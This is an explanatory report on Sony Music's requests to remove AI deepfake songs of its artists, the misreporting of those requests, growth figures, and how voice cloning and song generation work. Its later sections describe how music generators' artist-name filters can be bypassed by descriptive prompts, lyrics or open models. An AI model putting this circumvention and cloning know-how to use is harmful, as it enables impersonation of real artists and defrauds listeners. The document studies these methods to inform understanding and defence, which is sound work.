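# Sony Music's removal requests for more than 135,000 AI deepfake songs

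## What did Sony Music announce in March 2026?

On 18 March 2026 Sony Music, one of the world's three biggest record companies, said it had asked streaming services to remove more than 135,000 songs that used generative AI to impersonate its artists. Dennis Kooker, the company's president of global digital business and US sales, gave the figure in London at the launch of the *Global Music Report* (2026), a yearly survey of the recorded music market by the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI). IFPI is the industry's trade body and represents more than 8,000 record companies, according to KBC's *Key highlights from IFPI Global Music Report 2026*. The BBC reported the story first, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music has targeted 135,000+ deepfakes of its artists’ music for removal*, and much of the later coverage relied on the BBC's article.

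News reports use the term "deepfakes" for these recordings, which are made with AI and pass for the work of real artists who did not make them. Sony's figure of 135,000 was a running total. It had been about 75,000 a year earlier, and *Sony Music will 260.000 KI-Fakes entfernen lassen* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) gives the total as 260,000 by October 2026.

The BBC's article, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished, named Beyoncé, Queen and Harry Styles as targets, without giving a count of fakes for any of them. It said Bad Bunny, Miley Cyrus and Mark Ronson "may have been affected". Other outlets expressed more certainty about this second group than the BBC had. Music Business Worldwide changed "may have been" to "likely", The Daily Aus' *Sony calls for platforms to remove 135,000 'deepfake' songs* named Bad Bunny as a target, and Blunt Magazine listed all six acts as impersonated.

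### The harm Sony alleged and the remedy it asked for

Sony said the fakes cause "direct commercial harm to legitimate recording artists". Kooker added that the worst cases, which appear while an artist is promoting new music, could "potentially damage a release campaign or tarnish the reputation of an artist". Harry Styles fitted that description in March, when his album *Kiss All The Time. Disco, Occasionally* had just reached number one in several countries, according to Music Week's *Sony Music has requested takedowns of more than 135,000 generative AI deepfakes*. Queen, whose singer Freddie Mercury died in 1991, is a less obvious example.

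These allegations come from an interested party, and Kooker qualified the more serious ones. Neither the BBC nor Music Week reported a sum of money, a number of plays or a specific campaign that a fake had harmed. The harm is plausible, since a fan might play a fake Styles song instead of a real one, but Sony did not quantify it in the announcement.

Kooker asked for "clear, consistent and globally accepted AI labelling standards". Without them, he argued, fans cannot tell human work from unauthorised AI content, and the services have more difficulty acting against infringing uploads. He cited the French streaming service Deezer as a model. Deezer uses software to flag AI music, and Kooker said it was classifying 34% of the songs submitted to it as AI-generated. "Is it perfect? I'm sure it's not," he said, but he praised it for being open. Victoria Oakley, IFPI's chief executive, wanted other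 services to run such tools when songs are uploaded and called the problem "very simple to fix". In its report, IFPI also asks governments to make labelling compulsory.

A label of this kind would show how the audio was made but not whether the singer had agreed to it, so a licensed track and a counterfeit could carry the same "made with AI" label. That matters because Sony does not object to AI music as such. IFPI's report lists a licensing agreement between Sony and the AI music company KLAY, and a plan to develop AI products with Spotify. According to Music Week's *IFPI Global Music Report*, Kooker spoke warmly at the London event of AI products that let fans do more with the music they love, provided the products come from the artist and not from a tool impersonating the artist.

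Sony announced the figure of more than 135,000 on the same day the British government published a report on AI regulation and dropped its plan to let AI firms train their software on copyrighted works without permission. Sony had disclosed its earlier total of 75,000 in a submission to the government's consultation on the same subject. Because both figures became public during a debate over regulation, their wording deserves a close reading, though the timing doesn't make them false.

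### How a recording gets from the studio to the listener

Sony's options for dealing with a fake depend on its role as a record label. A label is primarily an investor. It pays an artist an advance, funds the recording, runs the marketing and negotiates licences for other companies to use the music. IFPI estimates that labels worldwide spent $8.1 billion on marketing and on finding and developing artists in 2024, which gives some idea of what a "release campaign" can cost. IFPI also lists "content protection" among a label's jobs, which means preventing leaks, theft and other unauthorised use. Sony's removal requests are part of this work.

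A distributor delivers finished recordings to streaming services. The biggest labels do this themselves or through subsidiaries, as Warner Music does with ADA. Musicians without a label can use a company such as DistroKid or RouteNote, which delivers their songs to the same services that carry Beyoncé. The distributor sends the audio file along with metadata, such as the title and the names of the artist, writer and label.

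A streaming service such as Spotify, Apple Music or Deezer stores the recording, lists it under the artist name supplied with it, and plays it on request. The service sets aside a share of its subscription and advertising revenue for the people who own the recordings and the songs. It usually divides this share, called the royalty pool, in proportion to plays. The money then goes through the distributor to the label or the musician. According to IFPI, streaming brought in 69.6% of the $31.7 billion that recorded music earned worldwide in 2025, and 837 million people used paid subscription accounts.

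None of these steps requires an uploader to deal with Sony. Someone who wants to release a song under Harry Styles's name submits it to a distributor, and stopping it depends on checks by the distributor and the service. IFPI wants distributors to verify their customers' identities and vet recordings before release, which suggests that some don't already do so.

Removing a song follows the same chain. The service can delete or hide the track, or the distributor that delivered it can withdraw it. *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit* (Smith, 2026) reports that DistroKid did the latter in October 2026, when it began pulling certain tracks from the services during a lawsuit by Sony's competitor Universal Music Group. A label that neither delivered the song nor runs the service cannot remove it directly. It can send a removal request and go to court if nobody acts on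 it.

### Requested, not removed

This is why the most common headline about the announcement, *Sony removes 135,000 'deepfakes' of its artists' music*, was wrong. According to the BBC's opening sentence, Sony said it "has requested the removal" of the songs. The Ghana Report and Graphic Online both reposted the BBC's article under that headline, so the BBC probably wrote it.

Other outlets repeated the mistake in the text of their articles. Hot Press' *Sony Music removes 135,000 deepfake songs from music streaming platforms* (2026) says Sony "has removed" the songs from several services, including Spotify and Apple Music. The BBC's article mentions those two services only in a separate passage about fake plays, so Hot Press may have taken the names from there. Mixmag's *Sony Music claims to have culled 135,000 AI deepfakes from streaming services* describes a request in one sentence and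 a completed removal a little later. RouteNote's *Sony Music removes 135,000 AI deepfake tracks* has the mistake in its title, but its text correctly describes a request.

The error has reached at least one reference source, a public database of AI incidents kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The database entry is titled *Sony Removes 135,000 AI-Generated Deepfake Songs Impersonating Artists* (2026). The AI-written summary under that title correctly describes a request, but it presents Sony's allegation of commercial harm as an established fact.

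Coverage had already confused removal requests with removals a year earlier, when Sony's total stood at 75,000. MusicRadar headlined its article *Sony Music says it has removed over 75,000 deepfake tracks*, but wrote in the text that Sony had "moved to take down" the songs. Several outlets reported the 2026 announcement accurately: Music Week wrote that Sony had "requested takedowns", Music Business Worldwide that it had "asked" the platforms, and The Daily Aus that it was calling on them to act.

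The figure of more than 135,000 counts the recordings Sony found and asked services to remove. It does not show how many the services took down, how long that took, or how many songs stayed up because a service disagreed or never answered. None of these outlets reported a figure for completed removals.

### Impersonation, AI music and fake plays

The London event covered several complaints about AI, and some reports did not distinguish between them. Three practices need separate names because they deceive different people and require different remedies.

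Impersonation means releasing music using a real artist's name, voice or likeness without permission. It can be done without AI, through a human soundalike or a false name in the metadata, but AI has made it easy to imitate a particular singer. For example, a Graphic Online photo caption says people cloned Beyoncé's voice to skim money from streaming services. Listeners wrongly believe that Beyoncé is singing.

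A fully AI-generated track is a recording whose voice and instruments all come from a generative model. For example, someone might type a description into a song generator such as Suno or Udio and release the result under the name of a made-up band. Listeners may feel cheated when they find out, but the track doesn't use a real singer's identity. Deezer reported in January 2026 that it was receiving more than 60,000 such tracks a day, twice the figure it had given the previous September. The big labels object to this music too, and *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned* (Tate, 2026) reported that by July they wanted it kept out of the charts. Sony also sued Suno and Udio in 2024 for mass copyright infringement. Both disputes are separate from the one over the 135,000 songs.

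In streaming fraud, someone uploads tracks through a distributor and inflates their play counts, usually with bots, to collect royalties. Because the royalty pool is finite, each fake play takes a little money from everyone whose music has real listeners. In the same week as Sony's announcement, a man pleaded guilty in New York in what Music Week described as the first criminal prosecution of AI-based streaming fraud. He had made $8 million from hundreds of thousands of AI songs that bots streamed billions of times, according to Music Business Worldwide. Such a scheme doesn't need a famous artist's name because it doesn't rely on fans looking for the songs.

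Impersonation and streaming fraud overlap. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI-generated music on its service in 2025 were fraudulent, so much of the money in fully AI-generated tracks evidently comes from bots. Someone could also use bots to stream a fake Beyoncé song. But an impersonator can earn royalties from real fans who play the song by mistake, while a bot operator doesn't need any listeners.

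The BBC covered streaming fraud separately from the deepfakes, under a later subheading. Hot Press defined streaming fraud directly after its account of the deepfakes, as if one explained the other. Blunt Magazine went further and described streaming manipulation as fake profiles posing as major artists and timing their releases around new albums and tours, which is impersonation. The OECD's entry attributes the harm to fake music that boosts streaming counts, although Sony's quoted complaint was that the fakes exploit demand the artist has created.

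Sony's figure covers only songs that impersonate its artists and that Sony believes were made with generative AI. It is not comparable to Deezer's figure of 60,000 uploads a day, which includes every song Deezer's software classifies as fully AI-generated, whoever's name is on it. The BBC also reported an unofficial industry belief that up to 10% of the content on streaming services is fraudulent, but that estimate comes from the discussion of streaming fraud and cannot be used to work out how many songs impersonate Sony's artists.

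## What does the figure of 135,000 count, and how fast is it growing?

The figure of 135,000 is a running total of removal requests that Sony began compiling no later than 2023. Sony has disclosed the total on four occasions, and the latest figure is about 26 times the first.

Dennis Kooker gave the earliest total more than two years before he spoke in London. In *Statement of Dennis Kooker*, Kooker (2023) told a US Senate forum on AI that Sony had sent "close to 10,000 takedowns to a variety of platforms". The second total, from Sony's submission to the British government, appears in Music Week's *Sony Music reveals it has taken down more than 75,000 generative AI*. Sony gave the latest total to the *Financial Times*, which published it on 5 October 2026. 송 (2026) reports that it covers requests up to the end of September, in *소니뮤직 AI 사칭곡 삭제 요청 26만 건 넘었지만…실제 삭제 건수는 공개하지 않았다*, an article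 on the South Korean news site Wikitree.

| Date | Running total | Occasion | Average per month since the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | close to 10,000 | Kooker's statement to a US Senate forum on AI | – |
| March 2025 | more than 75,000 | Submission to a UK government consultation on copyright and AI | about 4,000 |
| 18 March 2026 | more than 135,000 | Launch of IFPI's report in London | about 5,000 |
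| End of September 2026 | more than 260,000 | Figure given to the *Financial Times* | about 21,000 |

The monthly averages are approximate because Sony rounds its totals and the dates are a little uncertain. For example, Kooker announced the figure of 135,000 on 18 March, but 송 treats it as the end-of-March total. Counting from 18 March lowers the latest average from about 21,000 a month to about 19,500, which is still roughly four times the average for the year before.

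### The total doubled and the rate quadrupled

Between March and September 2026, Sony's total removal requests nearly doubled, from 135,000 to 260,000. The monthly rate roughly quadrupled, from about 5,000 requests to about 21,000. At the earlier rate, the total would have been about 165,000 by the end of September.

Some coverage confused the total number of requests with their pace. The summary line of Qué!'s *Sony exige retirar más de 260.000 canciones con IA* (2026) says the pace of notices doubled in six months. The total did double, but this understates the change in pace by half. Aristegui Noticias' *Sony busca retirar 260 mil canciones que imitan artistas con IA* (2026) avoids the mistake. It gives both totals and calculates from the difference that Sony made more than 20,000 requests a month.

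Percentages are also a poor guide here because the total started from a small number. It grew more than sevenfold between November 2023 and March 2025, far more than in any later interval, although Sony was sending only about 4,000 requests a month.

The averages also don't show how the rate changed between announcements. An average of 5,000 a month over the year to March 2026 could mean 2,000 a month at the beginning and 10,000 at the end, in which case there was no sudden jump in April. Sony may also have sent a large share of the latest 125,000 requests in a few batches. Four totals in almost three years are too few to show whether either happened.

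### What counts as one

Reports of Sony's totals treat songs and requests as interchangeable. Kooker spoke of "takedowns" in 2023, and Music Week used the same word in 2025. Music Business Worldwide wrote of 135,000 songs in March 2026. Schwarzkopp used both words for the 260,000 figure, in neighbouring paragraphs.

The difference between counting songs and counting requests matters because a distributor usually delivers a recording to several streaming services. If a fake Adele song appears on five services, Sony has to get it removed from all five, and could record that as one song or five requests. If every fake were on five services and Sony counted each request, the 135,000 would represent 27,000 different songs, and the 260,000 would represent 52,000. These numbers are only illustrative, since Sony has not explained its method.

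Repeat uploads could inflate the count in the same way. In its October statement, quoted by Schwarzkopp, Sony said it expected platforms to act quickly and to stop the same content from reappearing, and complained that this was getting harder. After a platform removes a fake, the uploader can submit the same file again, perhaps through another distributor. Sony would then need to send a new request, which might add one to the total even though nobody had made a new song.

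Sony may also have changed what it counts. The 10,000 in Kooker's statement covered deepfakes that Sony's artists had asked the company to take down. That condition doesn't appear in reports of the later totals. If Sony stopped waiting for artists to ask, it would have sent more requests even with the same number of fakes online. Kooker also referred to deepfakes and voice clones on "platforms" without limiting this to music services, so the first total may include videos or other material that was never on a music streaming service.

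Sony has not said how many of the recordings it confirmed as AI-made. A label can easily establish that Harry Styles didn't record a particular song by asking him or checking its files, but that proves only impersonation, not the use of AI. The classification of the songs as AI-made is Sony's own, though it presumably has good reason to suspect AI in most cases, given how cheap the tools are.

### How many requests succeeded

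송 reports that Sony released the new total without disclosing how many songs were removed or which services it had asked to remove them. Aristegui Noticias adds that the services' response times are unreported.

The little evidence on this point is old and comes from Sony. Kooker told the senators in 2023 that platforms pointed to loopholes in the law "as an excuse to drag their feet" or to leave the deepfakes up. That suggests some requests failed and others took a long time. But he gave no numbers, and he was arguing for a bill that would close the loopholes.

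Reports differ on who received the requests. MusicRadar wrote in 2025 that Sony sent them directly to the uploaders, but Kooker and nearly all later reports say they went to platforms. An anonymous uploader may never reply, so the success rate could depend a good deal on which account is right.

### More fakes or more searching?

The number of requests depends on how many fakes exist and how hard Sony looks for them. In 2025, according to MusicRadar, Sony's staff had to search the services for fakes by hand, which took a lot of time. The number they could find was therefore limited by the hours they could spend searching.

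Sony has been trying to get past that limit. Kooker said in 2023 that the company was in about 200 conversations with start-ups and established firms, some of them about tools for detecting unauthorized use of its artists' material. According to Music Week, he said at the London event that Sony was investing in companies whose products identify misuse. If Sony began using such a tool in the spring of 2026, that could explain much of the jump from 5,000 to 21,000 requests a month. Reports of the October total neither mention such a change nor rule it out.

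Sony says more people are making fakes because AI tools have become cheaper and easier to use. It also says the songs it has found are probably only a fraction of those online, but it has not published an estimate of the full number or explained how it would make one. Both claims may be true, but if many undiscovered fakes are already online, Sony could keep finding more every month for years even if nobody uploaded a new one. That makes the total weaker evidence that more people are making fakes.

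An independent measure of how much AI music people upload would help to settle this. Deezer publishes one.

### Deezer's count of AI-generated music

Deezer has regularly published results from its detection software since January 2025. The software checks everything distributors deliver, so the count doesn't depend on anyone searching for a particular singer. Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), and more than 30,000 a day by that September, according to its *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025). It published updates in November (Deezer, 2025) and January (Deezer, 2026), and its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) added the figure for June.

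| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of all tracks delivered |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% |
| April 2025 | – | 18% |
| September 2025 | more than 30,000 | 28% |
| November 2025 | about 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | about 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | almost 90,000 | more than 50% on peak days |

These figures go out of date within months. The 34% that Kooker quoted in London in March 2026 was Deezer's figure for November 2025, and Deezer had already raised it to 39%. Music Week's report of the same event cited September's figure of 30,000 tracks a day, half of what Deezer was receiving by January.

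Deezer received about 100,000 tracks a day in January 2025 and about 170,000 in April 2026. These totals come from dividing the number of AI tracks by their share of deliveries. Other music rose only from about 90,000 to about 95,000 tracks a day, so AI tracks account for nearly all of the growth.

The number of fakes has very likely grown too, since AI music in general increased sharply over the same period. That increase doesn't fully explain Sony's figures, though. Drawing straight lines between Deezer's data points gives an average of a little under 40,000 AI tracks a day for the year to March 2026, compared with 75,000 to 90,000 from April to June. Deezer's daily intake of AI tracks therefore slightly more than doubled, while Sony's rate of requests quadrupled. Perhaps impersonation grew faster than other AI music. Sony may also have searched more thoroughly, or worked through a backlog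 of older fakes. Some mixture of these seems more plausible than a fourfold rise in fakes alone, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

### Why 680 a day is not a share of 90,000

Sony's 125,000 additional requests over the six months to the end of September come to about 680 a day, which is less than 1% of Deezer's 90,000 AI tracks a day. That percentage doesn't measure the share of AI songs that imitate Sony artists, because many of the songs in Sony's requests may not be among Deezer's 90,000.

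Deezer does not typically tag what it calls AI-assisted music, in which a person makes part of the recording and AI makes the rest. If someone wrote a song, played the guitar, and used AI only to make the vocal sound like Beyoncé, Sony would want the track removed, but Deezer's software would probably not flag it. MusicRadar's description of the first 75,000 fakes covers such songs, since it says the cloned voices performed both original and AI-generated material.

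The two counts also cover different places and times. Deezer counts tracks as they arrive at a single service. Sony sends requests to an undisclosed number of platforms, possibly several requests for each song, and can object in September to a song uploaded the previous year. Even if every fake were fully AI-generated, nobody could work out how many reached Deezer on a given day from Sony's 680 requests a day across many platforms.

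Three unrelated figures near 60,000 are also easy to confuse. Sony flagged roughly 60,000 fakes in the year to March 2026, and Deezer was receiving 60,000 AI tracks a day in January 2026. In September 2026, Sony and Universal filed a second lawsuit against the song generator Suno, covering 60,202 recordings, according to The News International's *Sony Music joins AI policy group despite legal battles* (2026). These are genuine recordings that belong to the two labels. Aristegui Noticias reported that the labels accuse Suno of using them without permission to develop its models, and that Suno disputes this.

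### Fakes of other labels' artists

Sony's totals cover only its own roster. According to 송, someone posted a fake song and video as a new Taylor Swift release in March 2026, and the YouTube channel responsible has since closed. Sony's count would not include that fake because Swift records for Universal.

Scaling up Sony's total by its market share would not give a reliable figure for the industry, because it would assume that other labels' artists attract fakes at the same rate, and the targets are generally the biggest stars. Independent musicians can also find their names or voices on songs they didn't make, and, as 송 notes, they often have fewer resources to respond. Many probably have nobody searching for fakes on their behalf, so fakes of unsigned singers are less likely to be counted.

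According to Houghton (2026), in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*, Universal and Sony asked a court in October 2026 to make the distributor DistroKid reveal the scale of the AI songs reaching streaming services. A distributor's records could show how many AI songs passed through that company, but not, by themselves, how many of those songs impersonated a real artist.

### Totals released during a campaign

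Sony was lobbying governments nearly every time it disclosed a total. In 2023 Kooker urged the Senate to pass the No FAKES Act, a bill to give Americans a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness. Sony's 2025 submission opposed the British government's plan for AI training, and in March 2026 Kooker called for labelling standards. Sony still supported the No FAKES Act when the *Financial Times* published the latest total. Less than two weeks earlier, according to The News International, Sony had joined the Alliance for Responsible Innovation in the Arts & Media, an AI policy coalition with no other music companies among its members.

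Sony has an incentive to count generously, for instance by recording five requests for one song. It also benefits from giving a running total, which can only go up. Outsiders cannot audit the number because Sony has not published a list of the songs.

There are still reasons not to dismiss the figure. Sony sends these requests to get songs taken down, and would have to send them even if it weren't lobbying anyone. The services that receive them have their own records and could object if Sony greatly overstated the number. Inventing a total would be a foolish risk for Sony, which licenses its music to those same services. Selective timing is a greater problem. Sony chooses when to publish a total, so far after gaps of roughly fifteen, twelve and six months, and a quarter in which requests fell would not show in these totals.

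## How is a song made in a famous singer's voice?

There are two main ways to make a deepfake song. Singing voice conversion makes a person's recorded singing sound like another singer while keeping the words and melody. Text-to-song generation produces both the voice and the instruments from lyrics and a written description.

In an imaginary example, an amateur named Ben has written a ballad called "Late Trains" and wants people to think it is the new single by Carla Dunn, a star with a well-known voice.

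### Singing voice conversion

Ben and Dunn sound different even when they sing the same note equally loudly, because their voices differ in timbre, or tone colour. Voice conversion replaces Ben's timbre with Dunn's and is meant to leave the rest of Ben's performance unchanged.

The software first needs Ben's voice without the accompaniment. If he has only the finished song, a separation program has to extract the voice. In *YingMusic-SVC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a conversion system that first splits a song into lead vocal, backing vocals and instruments. They trained the separator on about 3,600 songs for which they had separate recordings of the parts.

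The system then computes a spectrogram of Ben's lead vocal, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. One neural network extracts the words, and another extracts the pitch curve, which tracks how the sung note rises and falls. A third network uses recordings of Dunn to summarize her timbre as a list of numbers, which should be about the same whatever she sings.

Extracting only the words is difficult because some of Ben's timbre tends to remain, which can make the result sound like a blend of two people. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues first convert the vocal into the voice of a randomly chosen singer, then extract the words from that version. They also adjust the target's timbre as the pitch changes, since a singer's high notes may be brighter than the low ones.

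If Ben's voice is much lower than Dunn's, the software can first move his pitch curve up an octave. Another network then combines Ben's words and pitch curve with Dunn's timbre. Starting from random noise, the network refines the noise step by step into a new spectrogram. A spectrogram is a picture of a sound, so a final component, called a vocoder, converts it into a sound wave. Ben can now mix the new vocal with the instruments.

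The amount of Dunn's singing he needs depends on the system. Some widely used programs must be trained on recordings of each target singer. "Zero-shot" systems such as Chen and colleagues' learn from many voices in advance and then need only a sample of the new one. Theirs was trained on about 2,000 hours of speech and 730 hours of singing. But according to *HQ-SVC* (2025), a singer's timbre is closely tied to their pitch range, and a zero-shot system usually has too little of the target's singing to determine that range.

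Chen and colleagues asked ten people to rate 20 converted clips. With clean studio vocals, the finished system scored 4.26 for naturalness but only 3.08 for similarity to the target singer, presumably out of five. With vocals separated from a full mix, it scored 3.91 and 3.06. The words lost more clarity, with speech recognition software getting about 19% of the characters wrong, compared with 9% for studio vocals. Typical faults in such conversions are cracked or off-key notes and remnants of the backing vocals.

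A similarity score of about three suggests an imperfect match, but the test was small and the system had not been trained on the voices it copied. A model trained on hours of one star's singing may well do better. *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal* (2025), which proposes a way of identifying cloned singers, calls the best clones "virtually indistinguishable" from real recordings and notes that the singer is unrecognisable in poor ones.

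Even a good conversion keeps much of Ben's performance, including his timing and the slides and wobbles in his pitch. *Vibrato Expression Control for Singing Voice Conversion with Improving Independent Control* (2026) presents a separate method for transferring the target singer's pitch style from a recording. Without such a method, a devoted fan might recognize Dunn's voice but notice that the singing style isn't hers.

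### Text-to-song generation

Ben gives a song generator his lyrics and asks for a slow piano ballad with a female voice. He doesn't have to sing or play an instrument.

A digital recording contains tens of thousands of measurements for every second of sound, so generating the sound wave directly would take a lot of computation. Most generators therefore work with a compressed version. During training, a network called an encoder learns to compress recordings, and another called a decoder learns to rebuild the sound from the compressed version. A separate model learns to produce new compressed sequences, which the decoder can turn into new music.

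In some systems the compressed version consists of tokens, which are entries from a fixed table. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, work through the arithmetic for MusicGen, an open model from 2023. Its audio has 32,000 measurements a second, which the encoder cuts into frames of 640:

- 32,000 ÷ 640 = 50 frames a second
- 50 frames × 4 tokens = 200 tokens a second
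- 200 tokens × 30 seconds = 6,000 tokens for a half-minute clip

Each token has one of 2,048 possible values, so it takes 11 bits to store. A second of music takes 2,200 bits, compared with 512,000 as uncompressed 16-bit audio. The first of a frame's four tokens gives a rough version of the sound, and the other three correct its errors.

A language model produces new music by predicting one token after another, much as a chatbot predicts text. It has learned from existing recordings which tokens are likely to come next, given the description, any lyrics and the tokens so far.

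Other generators use a latent code, which represents each moment of sound as a list of continuously varying numbers instead of an entry chosen from a table. These models usually start with noise for the whole song and refine all of it together in a series of steps. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that some of these systems can make a full song in seconds.

Many newer generators combine the two. *YuE2* (2026) describes an open model that first writes a score, giving the melody, chords, key and tempo in a text notation that a musician can read and edit. It then fills in the musical detail with 25 tokens for each second of music, or 4,500 for a three-minute "Late Trains". From the score and the tokens it generates a latent code, which a decoder turns into stereo sound. The developers trained the model on about 346,000 hours of music.

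Planning the song first seems to help. Expert listeners preferred the version with a musical score in 49.3% of comparisons and the version without one in 34.6%, with the rest tied. They were almost evenly split between YuE2 and version 5 of Suno, although YuE2's developers had picked the best of eight attempts for each song. Suno has since released version 6, but the result suggests that high-quality song generation is no longer available only on a few companies' websites.

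Suno and Udio launched without technical reports, so outsiders don't know exactly how they work. The recordings the companies trained on are at issue in the lawsuits.

An ordinary prompt gives Ben a competent singer who sounds like nobody in particular. To get closer to Carla Dunn's voice, he would need a generator that responds to her name, a description that happens to produce a similar voice, or a system that accepts a sample of her singing. Modrzejewski and colleagues list several research systems with voice cloning, including one that combines it with singing voice conversion in a single model.

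He could also generate the song first and then convert its vocal into the famous singer's voice. People may have used this method to make some of the fakes that MusicRadar described in 2025.

### When a prompt names a real artist

The main commercial generators forbid impersonation, and several try to block prompts that name an artist. Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2026) ban using a real person's voice or likeness without permission. Suno tells its users that songs may fail to generate if the request names a well-known artist, but admits that some material gets past its filters. The penalties range from a warning, which may be the only penalty for a first offence, to a permanent ban.

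Stability AI's *Why Was My Prompt Flagged?* says that the company's generator, Stable Audio, screens each prompt before making any sound and usually blocks those that name a specific real person to imitate. Google Cloud's *Lyria music generation prompt guide* lists "artist intent checks" among the safeguards on Lyria, Google's music model. Artlist offers the same model to its own customers, and its help page *Lyria 3* warns that an artist's name or a song title will stop the generation. According to Moises's *Can I prompt AI Studio with an artist or song name*, the company trained its models without artists' names, so typing one has no effect.

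These measures all concern the artist's name, but users can also ask for a style by describing it. Artlist itself suggests that customers describe the music they want instead. In *The Name-Free Gap*, Nagarajan and Dong (2025) tested both approaches with a small version of MusicGen and two artists, the singer Billie Eilish and the pianist Ludovico Einaudi. They generated clips from a plain prompt, from that prompt plus the artist's name, and from that prompt plus a few descriptive phrases. They then used software to compare each set of clips with 15 real excerpts by the artist.

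The name generally brought the clips closest to the real music, but the descriptions had much of the same effect. On one measure, the descriptions for Eilish worked better than her name. Nagarajan and Dong conclude that banning names may not fully prevent people from imitating a style. But they tested only two artists, and no human listened to the clips. The software compared the overall sound, so the results don't show that anyone would have recognised Eilish's voice.

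Lyrics may also point a generator towards an artist. *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) tested an open generator, ACE-Step 1.5, on the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, with any mention of the artists' own names disguised. A simple classifier trained on the generator's internal representation of the lyrics identified the artist 34.4% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a classifier that looked only at which words occurred and 1% for random guessing.

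Much less of this reached the finished music. A classifier identified the artist from the generated audio 10.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the original recordings. Some of that accuracy came from recognising the genre, although the classifier still beat chance when all the candidate artists shared a genre. The effect would probably be slight for Ben, who has written his own lyrics. It matters more when someone feeds a star's existing lyrics into a generator, and a filter that looks for names would not catch that.

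"I Run", a dance hit from October 2025, shows how an AI tool can produce a familiar-sounding voice without an artist's name in the prompt. Harrison Walker, half of the British duo Haven, sang the track and used Suno to turn his voice into a woman's. Some listeners thought they were hearing the singer Jorja Smith, who denied any involvement. Haven said their prompts included phrases such as "soulful vocal samples" but did not name an artist, so a filter for artists' names would have had nothing to block. However, Walker had promoted the song with the hashtag #jorjasmith.

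Suno also checks users' submissions for similarity to existing recordings and lyrics, according to its *Safety Center*. Heise online's April 2026 article *Suno* reports that the technology magazine The Verge easily got past these checks and produced close imitations of well-known songs. The Verge tested copying songs, so its results don't measure how often a request for a particular singer's voice succeeds. The checks would do little to stop "Late Trains", because a new song has no earlier recording or lyrics to match.

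A company can screen only what passes through its own service, so anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can avoid its filters.

### A real name on an ordinary AI track

An easier option is for Ben to accept whatever voice the generator gives him and enter "Carla Dunn" as the artist when he sends the song to a distributor. The recording is then an ordinary, fully AI-generated track, and Ben impersonates her only in the metadata.

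Loudest's *Suno Faces Copyright Concerns As AI Covers Bypass Safeguards* mentions cases in which AI-generated music appeared on official artist pages, but that alone doesn't establish whether the voices resembled the artists'. Sony has not published how many of the songs in its totals used cloned voices and how many used false names. The distinction hardly applies to some artists. Mark Ronson, whom the BBC named as a possible target, is a producer whose biggest hits feature other singers, so a convincing fake of his work might not imitate his voice at all.

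The three versions of "Late Trains" would need different materials and have different weaknesses:

| Version | What Ben needs | What a listener might notice |
|---|---|---|
| His own vocal, converted | A sung performance, a backing track and recordings of Dunn | His phrasing and vibrato, cracked notes, remnants of backing vocals |
| A generated song in a voice like Dunn's | Lyrics, a description and a generator that can approximate her voice | A voice that is only roughly hers, or an unnatural performance |
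| A generated song with Dunn's name on it | Lyrics, a description and her name | A different singer |

The generated versions may also have musical oddities, such as the unusual chord progressions and physically impossible playing that *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) found in AI music. The third version would disappoint anyone who knows Dunn well, but someone producing fakes in bulk might still prefer it because it takes the least effort and requires no recording of her.

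### How well listeners can tell

Most people are poor at recognising AI music. Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of Humanity*, using songs that people had made with Suno and posted online. They paired each one with a song by an independent human musician and ran the test in June and July 2025. Each of the 308 participants judged four pairs, and could choose either song as the AI one or answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell". That total excludes people who failed an attention check or already knew any of the songs.

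When people picked one of the two songs as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time if the songs had been paired at random, which is no better than chance. They were right 66% of the time when the songs were closely matched in genre and sound, perhaps because the remaining differences were easier to hear, and 75% of the time when the matched songs had lyrics. These percentages exclude everyone who gave one of the other three answers, all of which were wrong or undecided. With those answers included, participants correctly identified the AI song only 34% of the time.

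People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music. Older participants did worse. Participants commented on the vocals, the sound or the technical quality more often when they answered correctly, so these features did offer clues. All the Suno songs dated from February 2025 or earlier, and newer versions of Suno may give fewer clues.

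Listeners can also notice a difference between human and AI music but mistake one for the other. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), people who heard unlabelled music classified it correctly 56.9% of the time when it was upbeat but only 13.7% when it was calm, which is worse than guessing. About four in five thought the calm human piece was by AI, and about three in four thought the calm AI piece was by a human. These listeners evidently had a consistent idea of what human music sounds like, and the AI piece fitted it better.

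Neither experiment involved a cloned voice. The best evidence on cloned voices comes from speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues with clones from a commercial system. Participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right only about 60% of the time. The clones were therefore good at sounding like a particular person, which is what matters most to an impersonator.

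*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which 1,768 participants made 35,532 judgments of recordings, including fakes from 138 systems. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in an earlier comparison, but only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. If the same is true of music, fakes could also harm artists by making fans doubt their real releases.

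Singing may be harder to judge than speech because the instruments can cover small faults and pop producers routinely process real vocals until they sound slightly artificial. One expert told PolitiFact in October 2025 that people can be fooled "relatively easily" unless they have spent several hours listening to the artist. Someone half-listening to a playlist might never question "Late Trains", though a fan who has played every Carla Dunn album might reject it within a verse.

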